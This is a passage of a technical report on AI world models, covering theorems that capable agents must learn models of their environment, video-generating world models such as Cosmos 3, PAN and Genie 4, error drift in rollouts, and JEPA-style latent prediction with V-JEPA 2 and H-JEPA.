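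All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the extraction would work, but it did. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret. In that version, if the average regret stays constant, some error remains possible no matter how deep the goals are.

The experiment is weaker evidence about agents without built-in models, because its agents were designed to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it. The results show that the extraction program can find a model an agent already has, but not that an agent trained without one would develop one.

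### Why an agent that looks one step ahead is exempt

Suppose an agent only ever has to get the cup to the centre with its next push. If a gentle push works 70 percent of the time and a hard push 20 percent, it should push gently, and it should do the same if the figures are 21 and 20 percent. Its choice therefore shows which push is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. All actions are then equally good whatever the outcome probabilities are, so the agent's policy gives no information about those probabilities. With longer goals, the policy can give this information, because the experimenter can compare an unknown probability with a known proportion, such as 7 in 10.

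The same exemption helps explain the flaw in an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the controller has a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state, which would hardly count as a model.

### Randomness and hidden states

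Real robots do not observe the full state, and many learned policies choose partly at random. Cifuentes extended the theorem to cover both.

If the agent's policy is random, the extraction works only when δ is below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would pick the better one half the time, so it would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the extraction is less precise than for a deterministic agent. For 100 pushes, a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.2, the error bound is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

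The extension to hidden states holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Given unlimited time, a blind robot that moved at random would eventually complete the ten pushes without knowing it had done so. Its only informed decision is the first one, and to make that decision well it has to know the odds. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and points out that it depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state, so that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. It might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long.

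The extension is therefore correct, but we learn little from it about how a robot handles a cup that may or may not contain coffee. Nayebi explains that when part of the state is hidden, the agent's choices reflect an average over all the states that fit its observations. If a light push moves an empty cup 80 percent of the time and a full one 20 percent, an agent that considers both equally likely will bet as if the chance were 50 percent, which is wrong for either cup.

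Nayebi therefore proves a more limited result about agents that bet on their own future observations. Suppose two histories end in the same image, but the cup will almost certainly move after one and almost certainly stay still after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two histories must bet badly after at least one of them. To bet well after both, it has to remember what distinguishes them, such as how the cup responded to an earlier push.

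Other researchers reached similar conclusions in different ways. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If a bare table and a table with a cloth require different pushes, and every good plan reaches a point where the agent must choose which push to use, its memory at that point must differ between the two tables. Recovering the transition probabilities from that memory requires further assumptions. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assumed that an experimenter can restart an episode and recreate its history, at least approximately. They recover a model of the agent's future observations, not of the hidden state. For a robot with a camera, these results are more relevant than the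 one about a blind agent.

### What follows for language models and video

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which follows from the theorem within its assumptions. They also see this as a reason to build systems around an explicit world model, as LeCun proposes. That conclusion is much less secure, because if every sufficiently capable agent acquires a model anyway, a developer who trains a policy directly will get one too. A separate model may still be easier to train, plan with or inspect, but those advantages need their own evidence.

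As Richens and colleagues make clear, the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan. An agent could store a list of answers, with "lower the arm" for every k up to 6 and "raise the arm" from 7. The experimenter would recover 0.7 from that list, even though few people would say the list amounts to an understanding of cups.

The theorem also does not require any particular kind of training data. An agent built on a language model could satisfy it without seeing any video because, as Zhu notes, text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. The exemption for agents that look one step ahead depends on the goals an agent can achieve, so it does not apply just because a language model learns by predicting one token at a time. Many language-model agents complete tasks with many steps.

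But the theorem guarantees only that the agent has a model of the parts of its environment that its goals depend on. An agent that proves theorems in Lean needs to know how Lean responds to each step, but it doesn't need to know how physical objects such as cups behave.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent able to carry out a range of instructions must have a *partial* world model, which covers only the actions that are feasible for it. They also gave a planning program a language model, trained only on text, to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. When the program considered every move, it never gathered three blocks together within the limit of ten steps. When the language model first narrowed the options to feasible moves, the program needed five steps on average. The test was small,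 with four runs per method, and it used states described in words and ready-made skills for picking up and placing blocks. Still, it shows that a model trained only on text can learn enough about blocks to be useful for planning.

The theorem does not settle whether today's language models understand the physical world. It applies only to agents that reliably achieve long goals, and no current language model does so in household tasks. Their failures at housework don't prove that they lack a world model either, since an agent can have one and still plan badly.

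According to the theorem, an agent cannot become general without learning how its environment works. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and this applies to language models as much as to robots trained on video. They also see a safety benefit, because people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, even in settings they cannot model themselves.

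That would require a far more efficient extraction method. The current method needs a separate series of questions for every combination of state, action and next state. The experiment's environment had 2,000 of these combinations. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible states, or about a million trillion trillion.

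## How does a model learn the world by generating video?

A *generative world model* outputs images or video of one possible future, without having to list the probability of every possible next image. A second run from the same starting point may output a different future. Most of these models use *diffusion*, in which a neural network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains.

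### From frames to latents

One second of video at 1280 by 704 pixels and 24 frames a second contains about 65 million colour values. Generating them all directly would take a lot of computation, so developers usually start with an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the video into a smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the video from them. Training reduces the difference between the original video and the rebuilt one.

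In Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026), an encoder turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, or 12,288 colour values, into one latent token. The whole second of video comes to about 5,280 tokens, which the network handles much as a language model handles pieces of words. Nvidia took the encoder and its matching decoder from an existing video generator, Wan2.2, and left both unchanged while training the rest of the system. If the encoder smooths away a detail such as the glint on the coffee, later training therefore cannot restore it.

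### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Take a recording of a robot pushing a cup. Let z be the latents of the next few frames, and let c be the context, meaning the latents of the past frames together with the robot's action or a line of text. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size as z, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean latents. Between them it moves in a straight line, so its velocity is always z − ε. The network receives the mixture, the time and the context, and has to output that velocity. This method is called *flow matching*, and its loss is:

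Loss(θ) = E[ ‖ v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (z − ε) ‖² ]

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and v_θ for the velocity it outputs. The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the error in each number and adding up the squares. E is the average over many recordings, draws of noise and values of t. Training adjusts θ to minimize this average.

Suppose the latent is a single number instead of thousands, with a clean value of 3 and a noise value of −1. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 1 and the correct velocity is 4. Moving at that velocity for the remaining half of the time adds 2, which gives the clean value, 3.

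To generate a new future, the program starts from fresh noise, since it has no z to mix in. It uses the network to predict a velocity, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats these two steps until t reaches 1. The decoder then turns the resulting latents into frames.

The model generates the latent in several steps because the same push can have more than one result. Suppose the cup slides half the time, which the latent +1 represents, and tips over the other half, which −1 represents. A network that had to predict the latent in one step, with a penalty for squared error, would minimize its average error by predicting 0. Decoding 0 might produce a blurred mix of a standing cup and a fallen one.

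With flow matching, the mixture moves towards one of the two futures during generation. Suppose it has reached 0.4 at t = 0.5. If the clean latent is +1 (the slide), the noise must have been −0.2, and if it is −1 (the tip), the noise must have been 1.8. Noise values near zero are more common, so the slide is about five times as likely. The velocity would be 1.2 for a slide and −2.8 for a tip, and the average, weighted by those odds, is about 0.5. The mixture therefore moves up, towards the slide, which makes the slide even more likely at the next step. A mixture at −0.4 would have moved towards the tip. The result depends on the starting noise, and over many runs a well-trained network produces each future about half the time.

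### Whole clips and chunks

A conventional text-to-video generator removes noise from all the frames of a clip at once. The network can therefore use late frames to adjust early ones, for example by changing an object's starting position to suit where it ends up. This helps keep the clip coherent, but it rules out interaction because the last frame already exists by the time a viewer sees the first.

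An interactive model has to generate in order. It splits the future into chunks of one or more frames and generates each from the chunks and actions before it:

p(o₁, …, o_K | o₀, a₀, …, a_(K−1)) = p(o₁ | o₀, a₀) × p(o₂ | o₀, o₁, a₀, a₁) × … 

The chunk's length limits how fast the world can respond, because a key pressed during one chunk has no effect until the next. At 24 frames a second, a chunk of one frame lasts about 42 milliseconds, and a chunk of 24 frames lasts a second.

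*Game Worlds on Tap* explains how Genie 2, a model that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, generates video in a loop. An encoder turns the starting image into a latent. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) combines that latent with the keyboard input to predict the next one, which a decoder turns into a frame. For later frames, the transformer works from latents it generated itself.

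The history also grows with every frame. A minute of video at 24 frames a second contains 1,440 frames, or about 317,000 latent tokens at Cosmos 3's rate of compression. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes this growth as one of the main difficulties in making the model, Genie 2's successor, run in real time. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant part of the history, and it must repeat such computations several times a second as new inputs arrive.

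### Why rollouts drift

Parker-Holder and Fruchter also say that generating an environment piece by piece is generally harder than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies tend to build up. Part of the problem is that the history usually consists of real frames during training, but in a rollout it soon consists of the model's own output. Suppose the first generated chunk puts the cup a millimetre too far to the right and slightly blurs its handle. The next prediction then starts from a misplaced cup and a kind of blur that no camera recorded, so it may well be worse.

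A simple bound shows how fast the errors can grow. Let e_k be the distance between the cup's predicted and real positions after k steps. Assume that a prediction made from the real situation is wrong by at most η, and that an error in the model's input changes its output by at most A times as much. Then:

e_(k+1) ≤ A e_k + η

A rollout that starts from the real position has e₀ = 0, and repeating the step gives:

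e_k ≤ η (1 + A + A² + … + A^(k−1)) = η (A^k − 1) / (A − 1)

If A is exactly 1, the bound is simply kη. With an η of one millimetre, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps | A = 0.9 | A = 1 | A = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 mm | 5 mm | 6.1 mm |
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 15.9 mm |
| 30 | 9.6 mm | 30 mm | 164 mm |

The cup from the start of this report stands 30 millimetres from the edge. If A is 1, the error can grow so large after 30 steps that the model's prediction no longer ensures the cup is on the table. If A is 1.1, this happens after 15 steps. If A is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres.

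Ordinary housework includes situations where A is below 1 and others where it is well above 1. A is below 1 for a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, because the marble ends up in the same place from almost any starting point. For a cup balanced on an edge, A is well above 1 because a tiny difference in position determines whether the cup falls.

Generating two minutes of video frame by frame at 24 frames a second takes 2,880 steps. With an A of 1, the error in each step would have to stay below about a hundredth of a millimetre to guarantee a total under 30 millimetres. Real rollouts often do better than the bound because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors were independent, one millimetre per step would typically add up to about 54 millimetres, against a worst case of almost three metres. But if a network makes every cup slide a little too far, the errors are all in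 the same direction and don't cancel.

### Keeping a rollout on course

One remedy is to add noise to the past frames during training while still training the network to predict a clean next chunk, so it learns not to rely completely on any single frame. If a cup stands still in four noisy frames, averaging its position across them halves the error, provided the noise in each frame is independent. This training lowers A in the bound.

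Learning to ignore small differences in the input can also cause errors, because some of those differences are real. A network that has learned to ignore a millimetre cannot predict whether a cup will fall when the outcome depends on a millimetre. A model's own mistakes also tend to be similar from frame to frame, unlike the noise in this example, so averaging removes less of the error.

Memory deals with another kind of drift. If the camera turns away from the cup and back, a model that has dropped the earlier frames has to generate the cup again, and may put the handle on the other side. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3's visual memory reaches back as far as a minute. In their example, trees beside a building stay the same as they pass in and out of view. Other systems store an explicit three-dimensional map of the scene, which makes it easier to keep buildings in place. Genie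 3 has no such map, and its developers argue that generating each frame afresh allows far more dynamic worlds. Memory also preserves mistakes, so a handle that first appeared on the wrong side will stay there.

The most dependable way to correct the error is to make a new observation. A robot can predict five steps, carry them out, look at the cup and start the next prediction from what its camera shows. Even with an A of 1.1, its error would then stay below about 6 millimetres, plus whatever error the camera adds, instead of reaching 164 millimetres after 30 steps. This doesn't work for an imaginary castle, because there is no real castle for a camera to observe.

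### Cosmos 3

Nvidia released Cosmos 3 in June 2026 as a common base for robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. *Cosmos 3* gives the example of a home robot clearing a table after dinner. Today, the robot might need one model to find the dishes and make a plan, another to choose movements, and a third to predict the results of those movements. Nvidia wanted a single network to do all of this and handle language, images, video, sound and action.

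The network has two sets of weights. One interprets text and images and writes text one token at a time. The other generates images, video, sound and actions by removing noise. Attention in every layer connects the two, so a written instruction can influence the video.

One network covers all the distributions in Zhu's derivation because the user chooses which tokens start clean and which start as noise. It works as a forward model when the actions start clean and the future video starts as noise, as an inverse dynamics model when the video starts clean and the actions start as noise, and as a world-action model when both start as noise.

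Nvidia also had to make the actions of very different bodies comparable. Cosmos 3 represents a movement as the change in position and orientation since the previous step, with three numbers for the shift and six for the rotation. Three numbers could specify a rotation, but any three-number code gives some nearly identical rotations very different values, just as 359 degrees and 0 degrees are almost the same direction. For a car, the action is only the movement of the vehicle. For a robot, it also includes the movement of the hand and how far the gripper is open. For a person wearing a head camera, it includes the wrists and fingertips.

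This format leaves out motors and joint controllers, so recordings of people can train the same network as recordings of robots. It also leaves out force. A robot squeezing a rigid cup with 3 newtons has its fingers in almost the same place as one squeezing with 6, so their recorded actions are nearly identical, even though 6 newtons may be enough to hold a wet cup when 3 is not.

The action data come from cars, moving cameras, robots and people. Nvidia added computer-generated scenes of colliding objects, robots, traffic, human figures and warehouses, and published five of these synthetic datasets. These scenes are cheap to produce, and every action in them is known exactly because a program generates them. But a model trained on them can learn any errors in the simulated physics.

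In Nvidia's tests, the larger version, Cosmos3-Super, scored 80.0 for generating video from text, slightly ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 (79.1). It scored 79.3 on questions about driving, compared with 47.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini scored higher on general questions, 77.5 to 73.7. After further training, Cosmos3-Super scored 26.0 for predicting the effects of a robot's actions, compared with 23.0 for Ctrl-World, a model built for that purpose. A smaller version, adapted to control a robot, ranked first among policies on the RoboArena benchmark when Nvidia wrote its report.

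These scores show that one network can match or beat specialised ones across many tasks. They are weaker evidence that learning the tasks together improved the results, because the competing models also differ from Cosmos 3 in size and training data.

### PAN

Cosmos 3 predicts the future directly in the latents of its video. The PAN Team's *PAN* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, divides the work between a language model that predicts what happens and a video generator that draws it. The design comes from Xing and colleagues. In simplified form, PAN computes:

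p(o' | o, a) = Σ p(ŝ | o) × p(ŝ' | ŝ, a) × p(o' | ŝ')

The three factors are an encoder, a predictor and a decoder, and the sum runs over the possible latents ŝ and ŝ', where the hats mark the model's estimates. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had a similar division. PAN's encoder and predictor come from Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text. Its decoder comes from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator.

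A user of PAN types an action in ordinary language, such as "push the cup to the middle of the table". The predictor takes this sentence and all earlier latents and actions, and outputs 256 tokens that represent the next state. The decoder starts from noise and generates a chunk of video, guided by those tokens and the most recent frames. The user can then type another action. PAN trains by comparing the generated video with the real one, using flow matching, so the predicted latents have to contain enough information to draw what happened.

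The PAN Team chose a language model so that PAN could use knowledge of the world already learned from text, instead of learning it all from pixels. PAN is therefore something of a compromise between LeCun's position and that of researchers who favor language models.

The division also helps limit drift. Each step uses 256 tokens, so 60 actions add only about 15,000 tokens to the history of states. The decoder works on neighbouring chunks with a mask that lets each one draw on earlier chunks but not later ones, which smooths the joins and reduces the build-up of errors. Errors can still build up because the predictor trains on real histories but has to run on its own predictions, the mismatch described above, and because the decoder continues from frames that may already contain mistakes. The PAN Team reports strong results against other video generators and world models in simulating actions,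 forecasting over long periods and supporting planning.

Typed actions let PAN accept almost any instruction, but they are imprecise. "Push the cup gently" doesn't specify how much force to use. "Push the cup to the middle" is a more serious problem because it includes the result. If the video then shows the cup in the middle, PAN may have predicted that the push would work, or it may only have illustrated the sentence. A robot deciding whether to push needs a prediction, and the only way to get one is to describe the movement without its outcome.

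### From Genie 3 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind designed its Genie models for interaction. The first Genie inferred latent actions from unlabelled video, and Genie 2 turned a single image into a three-dimensional environment that a person or a program could explore with a keyboard and mouse (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 3, released in August 2025, was the first of them to run in real time, at 24 frames a second and 720p. Users moved through a world they had described in words, and could trigger events such as a change in the weather by typing.

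Parker-Holder and Fruchter also placed SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent for virtual environments, in worlds that Genie 3 generated. SIMA pursued a goal by sending movements to Genie 3, which was not given the goal. This matters when testing an agent, because a world model given the goal could generate a world where the agent succeeds. The range of actions was small, however. SIMA could move around, but events such as a sudden storm came from typed prompts, and the agent did not necessarily cause them.

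Genie 4 appeared in preview on 27 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a user can now change a running world in plain language, such as by moving the camera, adding a character or describing an event. Keyboard controls still work, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026). The model also generates sound, including the speech of characters who answer the user. Hang Qi, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, says in 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) that one model predicts sound and picture together.

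Google's Gemini models control what happens in the scene. Gemini Omni supplies knowledge of how real things look and behave. Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the generated video, breaks an event into steps, checks whether each has happened, and revises the plan if the user intervenes. To show why this is useful, 虎嗅网 gives the example of a kitchen fire. Smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should come on, then people should react, and a model that only continues the picture has trouble keeping track of such a sequence.

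Gemini's checks partly substitute for real observations, which an imaginary world lacks. They can catch a sprinkler that failed to start, but are less likely to catch a cup that has moved two centimetres. They also complicate the case for learning from video, since the sprinklers may come on at the right moment because of what a language model has learned about their purpose.

The same doubt applies to an experiment with robots. Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, writes a plan for a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the scene runs. Mynavi News describes a demonstration in which Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, plays draughts. Google DeepMind calls the method "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But Genie 4 receives the plan, which Genie 3 did not in the test with SIMA. If the caption describes the robot lifting a piece, the video can show a successful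 lift without Genie 4 predicting whether the fingers would hold it. The method could produce useful pictures for training, but it is a much weaker test of whether a robot's movements would succeed than one that gives the model only the movements.

Reports conflict on how long Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent. The Indian Express gave a limit of two minutes, double that of Genie 3, and 虎嗅网 took the same figure from The Verge. In mid-November, Google DeepMind promised "a few minutes of continuous interaction" on the model's page. When Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) directed users who wanted longer runs to Genie 3, whose new maximum was three minutes. Mynavi News reported at the time that, according to the official model page, Genie 4 could be used continuously for about one minute.

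The best figure for the version that subscribers can use is therefore about one minute. Two minutes may have been right for the preview, but Google DeepMind's page did not give that number. The claim that Genie 4 doubled its predecessor's limit makes sense only compared with the public version of Genie 3, which until November stopped after 60 seconds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had described Genie 3 itself as largely consistent for several minutes. Session length is also an imperfect measure of consistency, since a company may end sessions early to save computing power, and a scene can start to drift long before the session ends.

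Google DeepMind acknowledges that details change and objects may not persist in Genie 4's worlds, especially in longer runs, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around a scene. Genie 4 also struggles with several characters acting independently, exact copies of real places, and legible text that was not in the original description. IT之家's *史诗级进化！谷歌 Genie 4 世界模型开放体验* lists further problems that Google is working on, including delayed camera controls and complex physical interactions.

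The last of these is probably the most serious for robots. Google DeepMind's demonstrations feature rippling silk and flowing water, where many slightly different movements look equally convincing. But when three fingers close on a wet cup, a small error in friction or position determines whether the cup stays in the hand. A is largest in this situation, which is also where a robot most needs the prediction to be right.

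## What is gained by predicting abstract features instead of pixels?

The models in the previous section have to generate everything in view, and LeCun objects that most of it is not worth generating. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, gives the examples of each blade of grass in a field and each leaf on a tree. Nobody can predict their exact positions, and few robots need that information.

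Suppose the cup stands in front of a window, and the leaves of a tree outside fill a quarter of a 256-by-256-pixel image. If a model's prediction for each of those 16,384 pixels is off by 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the squared errors add up to 164. If the model also places the cup slightly too far to the left, so that 100 pixels are off by 0.5, that mistake adds only 25. The leaves then make up 87 percent of the loss, although only the cup matters for the robot's task.

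A diffusion model generating video of a tree has to learn to draw convincing leaves, even though they don't have to match the real ones. This takes up some of the network's capacity, and computing time whenever the model runs. Compressing the video first helps only partly, because the decoder still has to rebuild the leaves from the compressed version.

### Predicting a latent

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 as an alternative. It has an encoder f, which turns an observation into a latent, and a predictor g, which takes the current latent, and the action if there is one, and predicts the next latent. In its simplest form, the loss is:

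Loss = E[ ‖ g(f(o), a) − f(o') ‖² ]

Here o is the current observation, a the action and o' the next observation. The formula has no decoder, so the latent doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the scene. Training can reduce the loss by improving the predictor or by changing the encoder so that the latent omits whatever the predictor gets wrong. If nothing in the current observation helps to predict the leaves, omitting them lowers the loss.

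Leaving out everything lowers the prediction error even more. If the encoder gives every image the latent 0 and the predictor always outputs 0, the loss is zero and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. *SJEPA* (2026) removed the safeguards against collapse in one experiment, and the latents almost stopped varying. A low prediction error is therefore meaningless unless the latents still differ from one another. Generative models don't have this problem because a model can't rebuild different images from identical latents.

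### A slow target

The most common safeguard uses two copies of the encoder. A small example shows why a safeguard is needed. Let s be the cup's position, scaled to have a variance of 1, and suppose its correlation with the next position is 0.9. If the latent is w × s, the best linear predictor of the next latent has an average squared error of 0.19w². Halving w cuts this error to a quarter without predicting the cup's position any better, so training tends to shrink w towards zero.

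Now let a second encoder, the *target encoder*, produce the latent that the predictor has to match. The training program doesn't adjust this encoder to reduce the error. Instead, it moves the target encoder's weights θ̄ slowly towards the weights θ of the main encoder:

θ̄ ← m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

where m is slightly below 1. If the target is w̄ × s', the smallest possible error is 0.19w̄², whatever w is. Shrinking w no longer brings any benefit, because the predictor would just have to multiply by a larger number to compensate.

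This removes the pressure towards collapse but doesn't rule collapse out, since the loss is still zero if both encoders output 0. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and criticize the usual ones for needing careful tuning and lacking a theory of why they work.

### SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun's replacement is SIGReg, a penalty that discourages collapse. It compares the latents in each training batch with an *isotropic Gaussian*, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

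Comparing clouds with hundreds of dimensions directly would take too much computation. SIGReg instead picks a random direction u, projects each latent z onto it, and compares the resulting list of single numbers with an ordinary bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this shortcut, because two distributions whose projections match in every direction must be identical. For one direction and a batch of N latents, the penalty is:

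T(u) = N ∫ | φ(t) − e^(−t²/2) |² e^(−t²/2) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σ e^(i t u·z)

φ describes the projected numbers as a mixture of waves, and e^(−t²/2) describes a Gaussian bell curve in the same way. If all 256 latents in a batch are 0, φ(t) is 1 everywhere and the penalty is about 105. For 256 latents drawn from that Gaussian, the penalty averages about 1.

Checking only the mean and variance would not be enough. Balestriero and LeCun construct an X-shaped cloud of points whose coordinates are uncorrelated and each follow a perfect bell curve. Projecting the cloud onto a suitable direction gives a distribution that is not a bell curve. Their program uses 256 directions by default and draws new ones at every training step. In their experiments, 16 directions redrawn at every step could do better than thousands of fixed ones. The full loss adds this penalty to the prediction error and needs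 no target encoder. A single setting, λ, balances the two terms.

Balestriero and LeCun chose a Gaussian distribution for the latents because a developer doesn't know in advance which tasks the latents will be used for. If the latents hardly vary along some direction, any later task that depends on that direction becomes hard to learn. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an isotropic Gaussian, which varies equally in every direction, minimizes the worst-case error over such tasks.

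Das and Chaudhari dispute this choice in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026). They find that SIGReg doesn't reach its Gaussian target in practice, and that the target conflicts with the other half of the loss. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. SIGReg prevents complete collapse, but its usefulness probably doesn't come from a perfect Gaussian.

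### Predictable details and important ones

Neither safeguard determines what information the latent should keep. In the earlier example, the push makes the cup slide half the time (+1) and tip over the other half (−1). A diffusion model can generate either future, but a predictor that outputs a single latent does best by predicting the average, 0. Predicting the average works well only when the average is itself a plausible outcome. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) analyses this problem in text, where a sentence can continue in many incompatible ways.

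In the cup example, the error is 1 whether the cup slides or tips. Training can remove that error by making the encoder ignore whether the cup is standing. The loss therefore treats a falling cup the same as a fluttering leaf, although only the cup matters for the robot's task.

SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because the latents can get all the variation it requires from something else, such as wallpaper, which differs from room to room but is perfectly predictable within each one. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out more generally that an encoder with no information about how things move can satisfy such a penalty, provided the images are varied enough. LeCun's argument therefore holds when the unpredictable details are irrelevant, but counts against his approach when they are important.

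Giving the predictor the action as an input can help the features retain outcomes that depend on that action. If a cup tips when pushed hard and slides when pushed gently, knowing the push makes the outcome predictable, so leaving the outcome out of the features no longer reduces the loss.

### V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is the best-known test of whether a JEPA can learn mainly from video. Its first stage used more than a million hours of internet video, without action data. Training hid patches of each clip, and the predictor learned to predict their latents from the visible patches. A slowly updated target encoder processed the whole clip to produce the latents that the predictor had to match. The largest encoder had about a billion parameters.

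Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public dataset of people operating robot arms by remote control. Each action was the change in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. Training used no information about what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next latent for a given action.

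To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The planner then looks for the action a that minimizes

‖ g(f(o), a) − f(o_goal) ‖₁

meaning the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted latent and the goal's latent. It tries 800 random actions, keeps the ones with the best predictions, draws 800 more around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again.

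The researchers tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. For comparison, they used Octo, a vision-language-action model that imitates demonstrations, and an early version of Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator that they had adapted to take robot actions. They tested each model ten times per task in each laboratory, but used Cosmos only in the second:

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
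|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Move a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

With only ten trials per laboratory, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap in moving objects is too large to be luck. V-JEPA 2-AC did no better than Cosmos at grasping the box, which was hard because the fingers had to open wide enough to fit around it.

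V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose an action on a single graphics card, and Cosmos needed 4 minutes. Moving an object takes up to 18 actions, so planning alone could take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC also tried ten times as many candidates for each action, so it made about 500 predictions a second, while Cosmos made about three.

V-JEPA 2-AC's speed advantage over Cosmos comes partly from abandoning pixels and partly from using a smaller network. Cosmos had 7 billion parameters and generated each future by removing noise in repeated steps, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC ran a much smaller predictor once. The advantage does not come from a smaller latent, because V-JEPA 2's latent for one frame contains 360,448 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image. The comparison is from 2025, and Nvidia has since released Cosmos 3.

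The tests made the planning fairly easy. To move an object, the robot received pictures of the object in its grip, the object near its destination, and the final goal, so people had already done the long-range planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. When the robot's base was out of view, the model had trouble inferring which way a command would move the hand. In one test, the action it rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Checking the camera after every action makes such errors less serious.

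### H-JEPA

Without those intermediate pictures, the robot would have to plan many steps ahead. Errors would then accumulate, as they do in generated video, and the number of possible plans would grow exponentially. People avoid this by planning at several levels. Someone who wants coffee first decides to go to the kitchen, then works out where to put each foot while walking there.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, built a model that works in a similar way by stacking several JEPAs. The bottom level, level 1, encodes images and robot actions. Each higher level ℓ takes every second latent from the level below and combines the two actions in between into one *macro-action*:

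z_t^(ℓ) = E^(ℓ)( z_2t^(ℓ−1) )

a_t^(ℓ) = A^(ℓ)( a_2t^(ℓ−1), a_(2t+1)^(ℓ−1) )

E and A are learned encoders for latents and actions, and the number in brackets is the level. A predictor F at each level learns to predict that level's next latent, with SIGReg to prevent collapse:

Loss^(ℓ) = E[ ‖ F^(ℓ)(z_≤t^(ℓ), a_≤t^(ℓ)) − z_(t+1)^(ℓ) ‖² ] + λ SIGReg(z^(ℓ))

One prediction therefore covers twice as much time at each higher level.

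Planning runs from the top down. The top level L encodes a picture of the goal as g^(L) and looks for macro-actions whose final predicted latent ẑ_H is as close to it as possible:

minimize ‖ ẑ_H^(L) − g^(L) ‖²

The first latent along this route becomes a subgoal. The level below looks for two of its own actions that lead there, using the upper encoder to translate its prediction:

minimize ‖ E^(ℓ+1)( ẑ_2^(ℓ) ) − ẑ_1^(ℓ+1) ‖²

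This repeats down to level 1, whose actions go to the robot.

In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot called an ant had to walk to a goal. A single-level model called LeWM succeeded 18 percent of the time. H-JEPA succeeded 39 percent of the time with two levels and 73 percent with three, using less computation for planning than LeWM, but fell to 63 percent with four.

The higher levels also discarded detail in the way LeCun predicted. The ant's legs swing back and forth quickly, so their pose is hard to predict far ahead, while its position in the maze changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover both from the latents. Position remained easy to recover at every level, but leg pose became harder at higher levels.

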